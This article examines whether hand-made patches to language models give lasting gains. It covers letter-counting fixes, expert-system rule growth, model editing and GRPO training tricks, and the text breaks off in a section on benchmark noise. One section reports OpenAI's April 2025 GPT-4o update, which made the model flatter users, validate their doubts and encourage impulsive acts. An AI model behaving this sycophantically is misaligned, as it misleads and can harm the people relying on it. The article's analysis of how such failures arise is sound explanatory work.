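# Patches and Heuristics in Large AI Models: Whether Their Gains Last and How Undocumented Fixes Accumulate

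## What counts as a patch, and when is its gain stable?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build chatbots and software agents on large language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They improve these models partly through scale, with bigger networks, more text and more computing power, and partly by hand. When a model gets something wrong, a developer may add training examples, another score to the training loop, or a sentence to the model's standing instructions. A *patch* is a deliberate, limited change of this kind, made to remove a particular fault or raise a particular score. Some patches build in a *reasoning heuristic*, a rule of thumb for reaching answers, such as "work step by step" or "check the result".

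It is often hard to tell whether a patch's gains last, partly because "last" can mean several things, and partly because a patch can completely fix the complaint that prompted it while the model stays just as bad at all similar cases.

### How developers make a current model

Developers begin with *pretraining*, in which they train a network with random initial weights to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. A token is often a word or a piece of a word. The resulting base model has broad knowledge, but *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that pretraining rewards continuing a text, which is different from following an instruction.

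Everything after that is *post-training*. OpenAI outlines its own process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. These signals may reflect correctness, safety, or whether users liked the answer. Some come from a second model trained to predict human preferences. Others, called verifiable rewards, come from a program that can check the answer, for instance by running code against its tests. Frontier models still go through this sequence, according to *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026).

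The stages look different but do nearly the same thing to the network. Wang and colleagues write the update for all of them in one form:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} GC(x,y,t)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt (empty in pretraining), $y$ is the text that follows, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to each token of $y$. The coefficient $GC$ sets how strongly training raises or lowers that probability. In pretraining and SFT it is always 1, so the model learns to imitate whatever text the developers give it. In RL it depends on the reward, usually a weighted sum $r = w_1r_1 + w_2r_2 + \dots$, so adding a new signal also changes how much the old ones count. A developer who wants to patch a model during training can therefore change the texts in $\mathcal{D}$, the rewards that determine $GC$, or the methods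 that stabilize the updates, such as a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model.

Two more layers sit outside the network. The *system prompt* consists of standing instructions that the provider places before the user's text. The *scaffolding*, or harness, is the software around the model that manages its tools, memory and steps. Developers can change either one without retraining the model.

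### One fault, five places to fix it

An assistant might answer "two" when asked how many r's are in "strawberry". Real models made this mistake for long enough that the question became famous.

The usual explanation is tokenisation. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, show that GPT-4 receives the word as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as letters, and receives capitalised or punctuated variants as quite different pieces. The letter count is still recoverable, because the count for a word is the sum of the counts for its tokens, here 1 + 0 + 2. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) notes that a model with a finite vocabulary could in principle store every token's count in a table and add them up. Tokenisation may not be the main cause, since performance in *CharBench* (2025) tracked how often the letter occurred more closely than how the word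 split into tokens. The developer in this example is therefore patching a fault without quite knowing its cause, which is probably normal.

The obvious fix is to write a few hundred counting questions with correct answers and add them to SFT. This raises the probability of correct answers to those questions and to any others the network treats as similar, though the developer has little control over which those are. The model can fit the examples by memorising one word if they are all about "strawberry", but it may learn the procedure if they spell each word out before counting.

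With a reward, by contrast, a short program counts the letters and gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nobody shows the model how to count, so training reinforces any method that gets the right number, including the many bad ones. In one version of a test analyzed in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the count could be predicted 46% of the time by knowing only the letter in the question, and 59% of the time by knowing only the number of repeated letters in the word. A reward on questions like those reinforces guessing from the look of the word. It also does nothing for a model that never gets the answer right, because there is no success to reinforce. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed RL runs, treats this as the "cold-start" problem.

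Changing the training algorithm is less targeted. For example, allowing larger updates for tokens to which the model assigns low probability might help it learn counting sooner, but would also affect everything else it learns in the same run. Developers can also change the network itself, as Rabe and colleagues did when they added each token's spelling to the numbers that represent it at the input. In a model with about 800 million parameters, small by current standards, counting accuracy rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, and accuracy at naming the letter in a given position rose from 10.3% to 16.2%. Accuracy at spelling a word backwards was 0% with and without the change, because the models wrote the word forwards. For now, developers have to pretrain a new model to get these gains.

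Adding a line to a prompt takes far fewer resources and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Anthropic's *System Prompts* page lists the company's instructions for its Claude models. The prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.7 includes an instruction to think step by step when asked to count letters, and to number each letter before answering. This can help with any word as long as the model follows the instruction, but only in Anthropic's own apps, because these prompts do not apply to the programming interface that other companies' software uses to call the model.

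Or the developer could change the scaffolding so that the model passes the word to a counting program. That gives the exact answer for any string, provided the model calls the program. The model counts no better than before, and the error returns wherever the tool is missing.

### What a patch gains

The *gain* of a patch is the score with it minus the score without it, everything else being equal:

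$$\Delta = S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}}$$

An *ablation* is an experiment that measures this by adding or removing one component. The difficulty is that $\Delta$ depends on the model and the test as much as on the patch.

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, illustrate this almost by accident. Their subject was online shopping, but as a preliminary check they gave six models five letter-counting questions, 100 times each, with and without the reasoning mode that lets a model write out hidden working before it answers. One can treat that mode as a patch that installs "work step by step". Over all models and questions, accuracy went from 80.3% to 99.3%. Model by model, the picture is much less tidy:

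| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain (points) | Visible answers that spelled the word out, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 100% | 23.2 | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6% | 96.0% | 63.4 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6% | 100% | 1.4 | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0% | 100% | 26.0 | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% |

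The gain from step-by-step reasoning was either 63 points or nothing, depending on the model, so these numbers don't give a single figure for it. The last column suggests that the Claude models gained nothing because they already spelled words out in their visible answers. The gain also depends on the questions. When the right answer was zero, all six models scored 100% in both modes, so a test with only such questions would have shown no gain for any of them.

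### Four senses of "stable"

A gain can persist over *seeds and test conditions*. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, and rerunning with a different seed shows how much of a result is chance. Small tests can mislead. Verma describes a comparison on 36 samples whose ranking changed when the sample grew to 500. The test software also affects scores. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 85.1% in the vendor's report and at 82.6% in a reconstruction of an independent harness, a gap large enough to hide a two-point gain from a patch.

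A patch's gain can persist over *other models and data*. The gain from the step-by-step patch varies in size across models. One reason to expect the same of other patches is that models fail at the same task in different ways. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered "1" to counting questions, while LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts. A patch that stops a model from defaulting to "1" would do little for a model that guesses at random.

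A patch's gain can also change with *more compute*. A training method has a *performance ceiling*, the score it approaches as compute grows without limit, and a *compute efficiency*, which is how quickly it approaches that score. If a patch improves only the efficiency, its gain shrinks once everyone trains for long enough. The spelling change of Rabe and colleagues was worth about 8% of compute, and that advantage stayed roughly constant across a hundredfold range of compute. It also remained when they trained a smaller model on ten times more data. They warn that it may still disappear in much larger models.

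One of their ablations gave each token the spelling of another token, picked at random. Prediction error on ordinary text still fell from 2.912 to 2.901, and to 2.897 with the right spellings. The gain looks stable, but most of it remains when the spellings are wrong, so correct spelling information explains at most part of it.

Finally, a gain may or may not persist across *later versions* of a model, as Anthropic's counting line illustrates. The October 2024 prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.5 contains an earlier form of the line, but the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 have nothing like it. *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (2025), a blog post that calls such lines "hot-fixes", noted that they had gone by Claude 4 and that the new model still got the strawberry question right. The post infers that Anthropic had moved the behaviour into post-training. The experiment by Halimeh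 and colleagues is consistent with this, since they used no system prompt for the counting questions and the Claude models still spelled the words out. If the inference is right, the line's gain fell to about zero because a better fix replaced it. A before-and-after comparison alone would not distinguish this from a patch that had stopped working.

### A stable gain can still be narrow

A stable gain can still be narrow. Suppose the developer of the imaginary assistant adds a thousand copies of the strawberry question, with the answer "three", to the training data. The model will very likely get that question right with every seed. The same data would probably work on a competitor's model, on a model with a hundred times the compute, and on next year's version if the developer includes it again. Few gains are more stable, but the assistant may be no better at answering the same question about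 "cranberry".

A *retrofit* is a patch that yields the preferred answer on the cases that prompted it and changes little else. A patch *generalises* when the gain also shows up on cases unlike those. A patch that generalises may still not last. For example, a prompt line about numbering each letter can help with almost any word, then stop working when a new model does not follow it.

Something close to the cranberry case happened in April 2026, when ChatGPT's official X account announced that the chatbot could finally count the r's in "strawberry". Users tried "cranberry". In TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ... test* (2026), a reporter tested both words on GPT-5.5, which correctly counted three r's in "strawberry" but only two of the three in "cranberry". The reporter suspected a hard-coded answer, which is reasonable, but the evidence is very thin because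 it comes from a couple of tries by a couple of people.

Halimeh and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on counting letters in words, with 100 tries per question. With reasoning off, it counted the r's in "raspberry" correctly 95 times but was never right on "waspbewwy", the same word with every r swapped for a w. On two other made-up words it was right 99 and 90 times. With reasoning on, it was right every time on all four words. Pure memorisation doesn't describe the model well, and neither does a general ability to count, so the diagnosis is difficult even with this many tries.

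The test can also mislead in either direction. In the first version of the counting test in *Character Information in Language Models*, only 2 of 16 models scored above the level that shortcuts could reach. After the researchers rebalanced the words to remove the shortcuts, 14 of the 16 did, so the flawed first version had hidden a real effect.

### Two expectations

All this can be read as a warning that when a patch removes a visible failure, developers and users lose the evidence that a general ability is missing, and the failure returns in the next unfamiliar case. People who take this view can point to the cranberry example and to the older argument in AI research that general methods with more compute eventually overtake hand-built knowledge. If they are right, gains from patches should shrink when other people re-test them and rarely extend to unfamiliar tasks, and the patches should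 need redoing for each new model.

Others see narrow fixes as ordinary engineering. OpenAI describes its own updates as many minor adjustments, which it tests separately and then combines. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* makes the stronger claim that RL on the rewards of one domain, such as unit tests for code, lets a laboratory improve capability in whatever area it picks. On this view, enough narrow fixes cover most of what people ask for, and a few turn out to be useful procedures, such as writing out a word's letters one by one, which was first added to count the letters in "strawberry". If this view is right, most gains should survive re-testing and add up when developers combine the fixes.

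Both camps can agree about any single patch, but they disagree about the typical one and about whether enough retrofits together amount to an ability. The table of letter counts is a difficult case for both sides. A model that had stored the number of r's in every token, and could add, would count the r's in any word correctly, even a made-up one, without ever processing individual letters.

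## How do small fixes pile up during training?

In the 1980s, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) relied on a program that grew mostly by small fixes. Customers could combine the parts of DEC's VAX computers so freely that most orders were unique, and somebody had to check that the parts would fit and run together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote an *expert system*, a program that stores specialists' knowledge as if-then rules, to do this checking. He called it R1, and DEC called it XCON.

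### Six thousand rules

The first version, in April 1979, had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. According to McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981), DEC's specialists then checked the program's output on harder orders. Whenever they found a mistake, McDermott wrote a rule to correct it and usually several more for related cases that came up in the conversation. By September the program had about 750 rules, so special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task. This surprised McDermott, who had guessed in the spring that the program already had half the knowledge it needed.

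Adding a rule was easy because of how the program chose between rules. If two rules applied and one had all of the other's conditions plus more, the program ran that narrower rule first, on the assumption that somebody had written it for that specific situation. A programmer could therefore leave a faulty general rule alone and add an exception that ran before it. In 1980 the team added two unplanned abilities with almost no change to the existing rules. But whether an old rule still does anything depends on every narrower rule that people have added since.

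The team found out how much clutter its program contained when it rewrote the program in early 1980 for a newer version of the rule language. A direct translation would have taken a few weeks, but the rewrite took four person-months. It reduced 750 rules to about 500, although the new version did slightly more. The better language accounts for part of the reduction, but the programmers removed about 150 rules because the rules were redundant, one general rule could replace several special ones, or a simpler strategy made them unnecessary. The accumulated exceptions therefore did contain some general procedures, and people who could read all of the exceptions were able to find them.

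The number of rules then grew again. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984), an account by a DEC employee, puts the program at 2,500 rules. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) gives about 3,500, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives 6,200.

| Date (the last three are publication dates) | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
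| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| Mid-1980, after the rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1986 | 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

The raw count of rules exaggerates the problem somewhat, because about half of the growth was new work. Bobrow and colleagues sorted 2,500 of the added rules by purpose. About 35% handled new types of computer, and 15% extended the program's job, for instance to laying out cables. Just under 40% made major refinements to what the program knew, and another 10% made minor ones. By 1986 the program configured over 97% of VAX-11 orders, and Bobrow and colleagues judged the high cost of maintenance well worth paying.

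More worryingly, by 1987 DEC's programmers were changing about half of the rules every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. Soloway and colleagues report that the program still performed satisfactorily while it became harder and harder to change, so checking only its accuracy would not have revealed the problem. They also report that DEC had started on a successor in a new language designed for easier maintenance.

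### When the fixes have no lines of their own

DEC's programmers could read a rule, delete it and see what happened. This is harder in a system that learns from data, because a fix changes numbers that every other part of the system also uses. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) draws on experience with such systems at Google, and two of its ideas apply well to large language models.

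Sculley and colleagues describe a principle that "changing anything changes everything". Take a model that predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms. If a developer adds garden size, training will also change the weights on the first two inputs, because big houses tend to have big gardens and the three inputs therefore carry overlapping information about price. Removing an input has the same kind of effect. Sculley and colleagues extend the principle to learning settings, sampling methods, data selection and "essentially every other possible tweak". An added reward signal in reinforcement learning is one such tweak.

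Sculley and colleagues also describe the *correction cascade*. A team has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one. Because retraining is expensive, the team trains a small second model to correct the first one's output. Later somebody adds a third model to correct the second. Suppose the first model estimates every delivery time 10 minutes too high and the second subtracts 10. If an engineer then fixes the first model, every final estimate will be 10 minutes too low. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock, since making any one component more accurate makes the whole system worse. They suggest teaching the original model to handle both cases, or training a separate model for the new problem.

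The same thing could happen in a chatbot. A reward makes the answers too long, so somebody adds a prompt line asking for brevity. The next training run fixes the length, nobody removes the line, and the answers come out curt. Sculley and colleagues took their examples from experience with much smaller models and measured nothing, so they can't say how often this happens. They do explain how useless fixes get in. Engineers often test a group of new inputs together, find that the group helps, and under deadline pressure add all of them, including those that help little or not at all.

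### Adding up two gains

Whether fixes interfere is a question about numbers, so it helps to have a definition. Let $\Delta_A$ be the gain from patch A alone, $\Delta_B$ the gain from patch B alone, and $\Delta_{AB}$ the gain from both together. The *interaction* is the joint gain minus the sum of the separate gains:

$$I = \Delta_{AB} - (\Delta_A + \Delta_B) = S_{AB} - S_A - S_B + S_0$$

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with neither patch ($S_0 = 60$), 64 with patch A alone and 63 with patch B alone. If the patches were independent, the model would answer 67 correctly with both.

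- If the joint score is 65, the interaction is −2. This may be harmless, since it is what happens when two of the questions that A fixes are also among those that B fixes.
- If the joint score is 61, the interaction is −6. Now the patches damage each other, and the developer would do better with A alone.
- If the joint score is 70, the interaction is +3. One patch might get the model to spell a word out before counting its letters while the other gets it to add correctly, and neither is worth much without the other.

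Overlap also makes it harder to tell afterwards how much a patch contributes. In the first case, removing A from the finished model lowers the score by 2 points and removing B lowers it by 1, so each looks nearly useless, although together they add 5. Interactions are hard to measure because the formula combines four scores. If each score has the same independent random error, the error of the interaction is twice that of a single score. Twenty patches can be combined in about a million ways, so developers test very few of the combinations.

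### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI appears not to have adequately checked how a set of changes to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, would work together. The company had released five major updates to the model in about a year. The April 2025 update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own. The combined model was *sycophantic*. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

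OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. Adding it was enough to dilute the primary signal, even if nobody changed the primary signal's weight.

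The tests before launch mostly looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no deployment test measured sycophancy, and the company decided to launch based on the test and trial results. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it saw that the behaviour was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

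It is unclear whether the changes interacted in the strict sense, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no scores for the separate changes. Perhaps each change made the model a little more flattering, nobody was measuring flattery, and the small increases added up. In that case $I$ is zero, but the result is just as bad.

An invented example shows how close the two explanations are. Suppose training uses two rewards, one for accuracy and one for user approval. An honest answer scores 1.0 on accuracy and 0.3 on approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy has weight $w$ and approval has weight $1-w$, the totals are

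$$R_{\text{honest}} = w + 0.3(1-w) = 0.3 + 0.7w$$

$$R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6w + 0.9(1-w) = 0.9 - 0.3w$$

The difference is $w - 0.6$, so training favours the honest answer when $w$, the weight on accuracy, is above 0.6 and the flattering answer when it is below. If $w$ starts at 0.8 and each of two updates lowers it by 0.15, either update alone leaves it at 0.65, which still favours the honest answer, but both together leave it at 0.5, which favours the flattering one. Two teams could therefore test their own changes thoroughly, correctly report that training still favours honesty, and release a model that flatters users.

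Real training is less abrupt because it usually penalises drift. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, fully optimised training multiplies the odds of the honest answer over the flattering one by $e^{(w-0.6)/\beta}$. Starting from even odds with $\beta = 0.05$, the model gives the honest answer 98% of the time at $w = 0.8$, 73% after either update alone ($w = 0.65$) and 12% after both ($w = 0.5$). Each update alone lowers honesty by 25 points and the pair lowers it by 86, so the interaction is −36 points. But each update divides the odds by about 20 whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction in log-odds. Unlike in the abrupt version, testing each update separately would reveal an obvious 25-point drop, provided that somebody tests for honesty.

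### Goblins

OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update by going back to an older model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit that lasted through several models and was harder to fix. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming.

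The creatures were more common again with GPT-5.4, and a clue to the cause was how often they appeared under "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", a rate per response nearly 80 times that of all other responses.

The prompt explained only part of this, so OpenAI checked the training. It compared answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. OpenAI had designed one reward signal to encourage the playful Nerdy personality. Without the company knowing, that signal also favoured answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

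The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it did not directly explain the goblins in ordinary conversations. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. It believes the habit spread from one setting to the other and was then sustained by a loop. In its account, the reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned creatures. The model wrote more such answers, some of its answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and training on them strengthened the habit. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. A further search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

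The evidence that this reward was the source is good, but OpenAI doesn't report the most direct test, a second training run without the reward. The parallel rise is consistent with transfer, but also with some other cause that affected both settings at once.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it had started training before anyone found the cause of the goblin mentions, and it made them more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt. Employees noticed this as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the goblins.

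It is fair to call that instruction superficial, since GPT-5.5 kept the tendency and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove the instruction. In its defence, OpenAI says it also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data, which should help models trained afterwards. Unlike the instruction, these changes are the right repair if OpenAI's account of the cause is correct. But OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained after the repair, and a filter for creature words works only on a tic that somebody has already noticed. Goblins were on the first list because one researcher happened to have come across them. A habit of sentence rhythm, or of agreeing too quickly, could spread through the same loop, and a word search would not find it.

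### Ten thousand edits to one model

Neither of OpenAI's cases is a controlled experiment. The best-controlled experiments on how fixes accumulate come from *model editing*, in which researchers change a single fact in a model by directly altering a small part of its weights. They can test the model after each edit and continue for thousands of edits.

The most common kind of edit treats one weight matrix $W$ in a layer as a lookup table. When the model reads "The president of the United States is", an earlier part of the layer turns the words "United States" into a list of numbers $k$, the key. Multiplying by $W$ gives another list, the value $v = Wk$, from which later layers work out the name. To change the fact, an editor first searches for a value that would make the model produce the new name, and then adjusts $W$ so that the old key leads to the new value. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026),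 in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write the adjustment $\Delta$ as the solution to

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \lambda_1 \lVert (W_0+\Delta)K - V \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert (W_0+\Delta)K_0 - V_0 \rVert^2$$

The columns of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values of the new facts, and those of $K_0$ and $V_0$ are the keys and values of old knowledge that should not change. The two $\lambda$ weights set how much the new facts and the old knowledge each count in the edit.

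Researchers then score the edited model in three ways. *Success* is whether it gives the new answer to the prompt the editor used. *Generality* is whether it gives the new answer to a paraphrase of that prompt. *Locality* is whether unrelated prompts still get their old answers. An edit with high success and low generality is almost by definition a retrofit. Even high generality is a modest achievement, since a paraphrase is close to the original question.

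A toy case with two-number keys shows why edits interfere with each other. Suppose $W$ starts at (0, 0), and two facts with keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) should both produce the output 1. The smallest edit for the first fact gives $W = (1, 0)$. The second fact now produces 0.6, because its key partly overlaps with the first. The smallest edit that raises it to 1 gives $W = (1.24, 0.32)$, but the first fact, which was correct, now produces 1.24. Solving for both facts at once gives $W = (1, 0.5)$, which gets both right with a smaller weight norm. If the keys did not overlap, the order of the edits would not matter.

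Liu and colleagues ran 10,000 such edits, one at a time, on each of four models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Editors that did not account for earlier edits typically broke down after a few hundred. Editors that accounted for earlier keys lasted for thousands, but many of them failed too. AlphaEdit, one of the best known of these, had failed by about 2,000 edits on an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model. When an editor failed, the model lost the edited facts and also became worse at telling whether a sentence expressed a positive or negative opinion. Several groups had proposed trimming each change to the weights as a remedy, but this let an editor that did not account for earlier edits last only a few hundred edits longer.

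They also proved limits on how large the weights can grow in the worst case, provided that the keys and the required changes stay bounded. After $t$ edits the limit grows in proportion to $t$ for editors that ignore the past, and in proportion to $\log t$ for editors that take account of earlier keys. For their own method it stays constant. That method keeps a running summary of all earlier keys and uses it to arrive, after every edit, at the same weights that solving for all the edits together would have given. The equivalence is exact when each edited layer has its own separate objective, and can fail when changes in one layer alter the keys in the next. On Qwen3-8B the results held up well:

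| Measure | CounterFact, 1,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | ZsRE, 1,000 edits | ZsRE, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 98.8% | 91.3% | 94.8% | 90.9% |
| Generality | 54.4% | 49.0% | 89.1% | 84.5% |
| Locality | 11.3% | 8.8% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU test) | 72.5% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 70.5% |

Scores on every measure fell little between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, so accumulation alone does not necessarily ruin a model. But the edits to CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts, were narrow from the start, and only about half of them carried over to a paraphrase. The locality scores are also very low, and it is odd that a model could change so many unrelated answers and still do well on a general knowledge test. The "unrelated" prompts may be closer to the edited facts than the name suggests, or the measure may be very strict. Either way, nearly all of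 the shortfall was there after the first 1,000 edits.

Other groups agree that sequential edits do damage, and mostly attribute it to drift in the weights. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) traces the loss of general abilities to noise that each edit adds, which moves the edited matrix away from its original state. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier editing methods had deteriorated badly after 4,000 edits on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. It also reports that a method limiting how far the edited model moves from the original preserved the model's general abilities.

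*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) is more pessimistic. In its idealised worst case, where the errors all push the same way, the distortion of a model's internal states grows in proportion to the number of edits and is greatest along the directions in which those states normally vary least. The calculation assumes that these directions stay fixed, but in the paper's measurements on several models, they drifted quickly as edits accumulated. Later edits therefore change a network organised differently from the one that the first edits altered, so the real damage can be worse than the formula predicts.

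What breaks also depends on the system. *SAKE* (2025) tested edits to what audio-language models know about sounds. With some methods, the models lost earlier edits after only a few new ones. Edits succeeded less often and generalised less well, but the models' unrelated knowledge mostly stayed intact. Ordinary fine-tuning of the audio part was among the more durable methods, ahead of some specialised editors.

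It is uncertain how much of this applies to commercial chatbots. OpenAI combines many adjustments in one round of post-training, which is closer to solving for all the edits together than to making them one by one. This should reduce forgetting, but it doesn't fix an objective that leaves something out, and the GPT-4o update failed even though OpenAI had trained the changes together.

A single fact is also easier to edit in isolation than a single way of reasoning. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reforming the Mechanism*, tried to edit single patterns of inference in Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model. One faulty pattern is to conclude that a patient without bleeding has no aneurysm, when an aneurysm will show up on a scan as bleeding or swelling. A good edit should correct this error in every subject, from medicine to mathematics, and leave valid inferences alone. In their first experiments they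 fine-tuned the model on one example of a pattern at a time. Larger training steps made the correction carry over to more examples of the same pattern, but also damaged more of the other patterns.

They then looked for the cause inside the network. For each pattern, they estimated which internal connections contributed most to the right answer and called the top-ranking set its *circuit*. They edited one pattern, measured how much accuracy changed on each of the others, and compared that change with the distance between the circuits. The closer two circuits were, the more an edit to one pattern affected the other, as with overlapping keys in the toy case. The correlation held across random seeds, different amounts of editing and subsets of the data. However, the measure uses the absolute size of the change, so it also counts improvements in other patterns as interference, which weakens the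 correlation as evidence of harm.

Lei and colleagues call this relation a law and use it to prepare a model before editing. Their method, REdit, first trains the network to use similar circuits for examples of the same pattern and different circuits for different patterns, then makes the correction. On logic problems at three levels of difficulty, REdit achieved better generality and locality than the other editing methods they tried. The method is demanding for a small fix because it requires reorganising part of the model first.

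## Do tricks for training reasoning hold up when re-tested?

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts hundreds of papers from 2025 on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Many such papers propose a small change to one standard algorithm and report a higher score on mathematics tests. When other groups re-tested some of these changes, a few gains held up, many depended on the starting model or the training data, and some were probably noise.

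### GRPO and the usual tricks

The standard algorithm is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which comes from the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024. For each problem, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, often 8 or 16, and a checker gives each one a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then works out how much better each answer did than the rest of its group, which is its *advantage*:

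$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. If 2 of 8 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If 7 of 8 are right, the wrong answer gets −2.65 and each right one gets +0.38. If all 8 are right or all 8 are wrong, the rewards don't differ, so the problem contributes nothing to training.

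Training then raises or lowers the probability of every token in an answer according to that answer's advantage. It maximises

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's new probability divided by the probability it had when the model wrote the answer. With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, a token in a good answer earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%. This *clipping* keeps any one batch of answers from changing the model too much. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting away from an earlier model.

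The common tricks each change one part of this:

- *Normalisation* divides the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, by the spread in the whole batch, or by nothing.
- *Asymmetric clipping*, or "clip higher", raises the upper limit, typically from 1.2 to 1.28, so that unlikely tokens have more room to become likely.
- *Length penalties* take reward away from answers that run close to the length limit.
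- *Filtering* leaves out problems that the model always or never solves, or answers that the length limit cut off.
- *Loss averaging* decides whether every answer counts equally, as in the formula above, or every token does.

The published advice on these tricks conflicts. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, REINFORCE++ uses the whole batch's, and Dr. GRPO drops this step because it distorts how much hard and easy problems count. GRPO gives every answer equal weight, while DAPO, a popular successor, gives every token equal weight. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compared nine recipes for small reasoning models from January to October 2025. It sorted their techniques into nine types and found that each recipe used between two and seven of them. Eight of the nine recipes also split training into stages.

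All of these recipes came with evidence of improvement. They can't all be the best general choice, but each could be right for the model and data its inventors used. Some of the reported improvements may also not have been real.

### How much of a gain is noise?

Many of these papers report scores on AIME, an American school mathematics contest with 30 problems a year. One problem is therefore worth 3.3 points, and a five-point gain is one and a half problems. For a model that gets about 30% right, the standard error of a single run is

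$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{30}} \approx 0.084$$

or about 8 points. Part of this error comes from the model, which picks its words partly at random and may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Running the test again with other seeds and averaging the scores removes that part. The rest comes from the choice of problems, since 30 problems are a small sample of what the contest could have asked, and no number of seeds will help with that.

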